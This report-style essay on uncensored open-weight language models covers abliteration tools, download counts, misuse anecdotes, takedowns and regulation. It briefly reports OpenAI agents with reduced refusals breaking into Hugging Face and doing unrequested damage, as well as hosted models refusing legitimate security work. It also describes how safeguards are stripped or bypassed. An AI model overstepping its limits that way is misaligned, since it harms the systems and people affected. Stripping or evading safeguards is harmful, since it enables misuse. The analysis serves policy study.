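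The case offers little support for uncensored models in particular. Hugging Face named the standard GLM-5.2 and did not report altering it, so an ordinary open model was apparently enough. Refusal training may not have been the obstacle, because companies also put separate filters around their hosted models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model. Altering a model's weights does not remove a filter on someone else's server. Under composable alignment, Hartford wanted limits in roughly the same place, in the service rather than the model, but they can evidently be just as clumsy there.

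It is much better evidence for ordinary open weights. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to run GLM-5.2, and it could keep sensitive data in-house, which no hosted model would have allowed. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using them to investigate when the two security teams made contact. A smaller victim might not have had the staff or hardware to do the same.

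Vetted access, in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for approved defenders, would have solved part of the problem if Hugging Face had already had it. OpenAI added the company to such a programme afterwards. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that the labs should move towards such "controlled capability allocation" rather than simply remove their safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, objected that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". Defenders can use vetted access alongside models they run themselves. Hugging Face advised them to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

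The incident also complicates the case for fewer limits. The models that broke in were very capable, OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals, and they did damage that nobody had asked for.

### Weidmann's argument about power

Philipp Weidmann develops Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. In an interview with NPR, he defended uncensored models by objecting that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he said creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

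Weidmann is right that access is unequal. OpenAI could run its best models with reduced refusals while the public could not. Anthropic says in its constitution that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. The labs also give vetted access to organisations they select.

Public uncensored models might not correct the imbalance. The labs would still have far more computing power, and they would still have stronger models, since open ones trailed by somewhat less than a year according to the estimate NPR cites. Weidmann gives little reason for his prediction of "forever."

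He also assumes that access makes everyone more equal. That is plausible when people use models to do research, speak freely or defend their own computers, as Hugging Face did, but it fails when one person uses a model against another. A stalker with an uncensored model gains power over his victim, and she can't undo that by downloading the same model.

There are other ways to limit the power of AI companies, such as outside audits and laws on what they may do with their unrestricted models, but none would have given Hugging Face a working model when it needed one. Hugging Face got one from Zhipu's open weights, which came with whatever refusals Zhipu had trained into them.

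## How the models are used and whether they can be contained, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computer, so researchers have counted the uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face and the applications developers build on them, and have read what users write on forums. The counts are large and rising, but they are a poor measure of how much harm the models do.

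### Counting models and downloads

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had removed their safeguards. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Five accounts had 60.6% of those downloads, although the paper's abstract attributes that share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65.

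One person can account for several downloads, because someone who starts the same model on a fresh rented server downloads it again, and Hugging Face does not publish figures per user. One ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as the whole collection. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "jailbreak", which can pick up models that nobody stripped of safeguards. One of the busiest accounts seems, from its name, to belong to alignment researchers.

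Sokhansanj then tested a selection of the altered models and five unaltered ones with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. An AI model graded the replies and counted vague, partial answers as compliance, so some of the help the altered models gave was probably of little use.

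In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped which models people had built from which others, and on what data, then used an algorithm to infer which ones lacked safeguards. It flagged 11,598 of 17,104 models. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models at random, and all 84 were uncensored by their definition. But that definition covers any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. Their most striking figure, 19 million downloads, is for one of these base models, which the French company Mistral released for others to train further.

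Their evidence about use is more direct. They found 188 AI applications through web directories, and 52 of these ran on uncensored models. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

However, Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, alongside hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play they found sexualised children, which few people on either side would defend. But erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries, and Hartford gave it as an example of a legitimate use. A total that includes both can't settle whether the models are used mostly by criminals.

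### Dolphin's share of the applications

The research company 10a Labs (2026) published the most detailed count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on home computers. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model.

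Dolphin was used in 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because a popular model registry offers Dolphin by default and developers can add it with almost no work. The company gives less weight to how much Dolphin's creator has published, citing 1,566 repositories under a single account. That figure includes repackaged copies, and 10a Labs did not investigate who runs any of the accounts it counted. Since Hartford's group now goes by Quixi AI, the figure is not a reliable measure of his own output.

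A model family's share of applications also doesn't measure how much people use it. Only 109 applications used models from another producer, but they had 4,264 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The applications built on Dolphin, or on any other identified family, had fewer. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. Many are probably hobby projects that few people besides their makers have run.

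10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as malicious by design, but does not report how many of these run on Dolphin. It does describe one developer who built two hacking tools on Dolphin, so on the published figures the number could be anything from a couple to all 411. Applying Dolphin's 30% share to the 411 would give about 125, if Dolphin is as common among the malicious applications as among the rest.

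The 25% figure is uncertain. One AI classifier sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. 10a Labs called the other 75% "ambiguous" and reported no harmless category, though about one application in six was a tool for processing documents. The definition of "malicious" was also broad and included content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. The collection held 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of these were labelled malicious, at least 145 of the 411 applications with that label were of other kinds.

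Public code is also an imperfect measure of harm. Counting it can overstate harm, because a malware generator on GitHub may never have produced a working attack, and can understate it, because a fraudster who runs Dolphin privately leaves nothing to count. The study provides no way to tell which error is larger.

### Venice.ai

Dolphin has also become a commercial product. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice reported that, by its own measure, the uncensored version refused 2.2% of requests. According to 10a Labs, Venice sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

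The commissioned model spread beyond the customer, and other people repackaged it 73 times, about thirty times the average for an original model in the study. On GitHub, 77 projects used either that model or Venice's paid service. They ranged from coding assistants to at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

Under Hartford's composable alignment, Venice decides on the limits, and it has made the near-absence of refusals a selling point. Venice can still close the account of a customer on its hosted service, but it has no such control over anyone who downloads and runs one of the 73 repackaged copies.

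### Reported misuse and legitimate use

In May 2026, NPR reported some cases of how people use these models. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with altered models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, Weidmann's abliteration program.

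These accounts are anecdotal, as NPR acknowledged. The first two are boasts by people with reasons to exaggerate, and the third shows an intention. None mentions Dolphin or shows that a model helped anyone complete a crime. NPR also noted that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails in place to plan mass violence, so even a confirmed case would not show that the missing safeguards made the difference.

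The evidence of legitimate use is no better. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and assist cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Both know the field, but they described possible uses and gave no figures. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a concrete example of the need. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests for security work, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. Those refusals, like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, support having an alternative to the big labs' hosted models, but the alternative need not be uncensored.

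Hunter worried less about the information altered models provide than about the encouragement they give. He described them responding to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm ("Oh, what a great idea") and imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. Weidmann told NPR that AI is an information tool much like a search engine. Hunter's example is a good reply, because a search engine doesn't encourage its users. Studies comparing a model's answers with the internet would also miss this problem, since they measure what people can find out and not what they feel encouraged to do.

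### GLM-5.3 and the evidence from 2023

Much of the older evidence concerns models that could give crude answers about bombs but could do little on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu AI's latest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as could a model that Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

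Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but others have reported similar findings about the model's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that a US government testing centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It also reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model in the firm's tests. Irregular still placed it behind the leading models. Fasano and colleagues accepted that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

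On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco (2026) summarises the argument in *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer run, because a month is short and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

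The 2023 Llama 2 experiments showed that outsiders could remove safety training cheaply, and this evidence still applies. Nothing about GLM-5.3 suggests that greater ability makes the safeguards harder to remove. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that when Anthropic's researchers removed them, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The reassuring findings are less reliable now. The 2024 judgement that open models added little marginal risk in cybersecurity was made when the models could do far less.

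But most uncensored models are still small. In the 10a Labs collection, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and the older findings probably describe those fairly well. The danger has grown mainly among the largest models, and there is also less time to prepare for it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

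### Hugging Face's rules and the copies they miss

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An uncensored model does not necessarily break these rules, since a person can remove a model's refusals without designing it for hacking. More than 6,500 models on the site had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker.

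In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A third party's version advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

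The policy's distinction is defensible, but this enforcement is hard to justify. If a model's label determines whether it breaks the policy, makers can comply by choosing a less provocative name; otherwise, the ransomware claim should have been enough to trigger enforcement. The problem extends to image models, although the policy there is clearer. It bans sexual content "created without explicit consent", yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

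Researchers who know the method well are also unsure where to draw the line. Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the altered model to everyone. This is the convenience argument for takedowns, and Dolphin's success supports it, because developers chose the model that was easiest to add.

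Taking down an original model does not remove the copies that other people have repackaged and posted on several sites. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published only one model, so there is no short list of makers to remove. Production has also sped up, from about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later output, so production by other means seems to have grown as well.

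Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which led 10a Labs to call this the narrowest point in the supply. Acting against these accounts would reach more copies than acting against producers, but it could also affect many other models, because uncensored models were a sideline in one account's collection of more than 26,000. Someone else might also take over the work, which is largely automated. Hugging Face no longer hosts another of the three accounts, which had made 936 copies. 10a Labs wrote that those models persist elsewhere but did not count them. Such a count would be the best available test of whether these removals work.

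A recent malware case shows how hard it is to contain model files even when nobody defends them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face that found five carrying hidden malware, including two advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face disabled them after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available on another service when Faisal wrote.

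A June 2026 column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. That is sensible advice for hacking, whatever governments decide about open weights. It does not help victims of bombings or of sexual images made without consent, because software patches cannot prevent those harms.

### Removing the knowledge instead of the refusal

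Hartford's remark that the information is already in the base model suggests a different remedy, keeping the most dangerous information out of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

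Filtering works because abliteration can release only what a model already knows. Filtering would also preserve most of what Hartford wanted from an uncensored model, since writing fiction like *Game of Thrones* doesn't require a weapons protocol. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool. The models they tested were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed.

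Cybersecurity is a harder case because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A filter strong enough to stop GLM-5.3 from building attacks might also make it a poor programmer. Filtering also can't help with weights that are already public.

Developers can filter training data and also test how dangerous a model becomes when fine-tuned for harm, as critics of open release have long wanted. OpenAI did both with its 2025 open-weight models. It filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data. Before release, it fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This roughly simulates what a determined outsider could do to the model, though OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself.

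### Lawmakers and the people who modify models

In late April 2026 NCITE hosted a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction", and that it was available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The difference matters for policy because police can pursue an illicit trade under existing law, whereas Congress would have to decide whether to restrict models that people now share openly. Lawmakers who see a model answer a question also can't tell from the demonstration whether the answer would work, or whether the same person could have found it elsewhere.

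The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Undoing the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost less than 1/2,700 of what Meta's computing had cost, so whoever did it would fall far below that threshold.

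The threshold reasonably spares small firms that adapt a model to their own work. But it measures effort, and removing safeguards takes so little that someone who does this and publishes the result will usually have no duties as a provider. The original developer keeps its duties, and the developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. In practice, the Act therefore depends on those developers to anticipate what others will do to their models.
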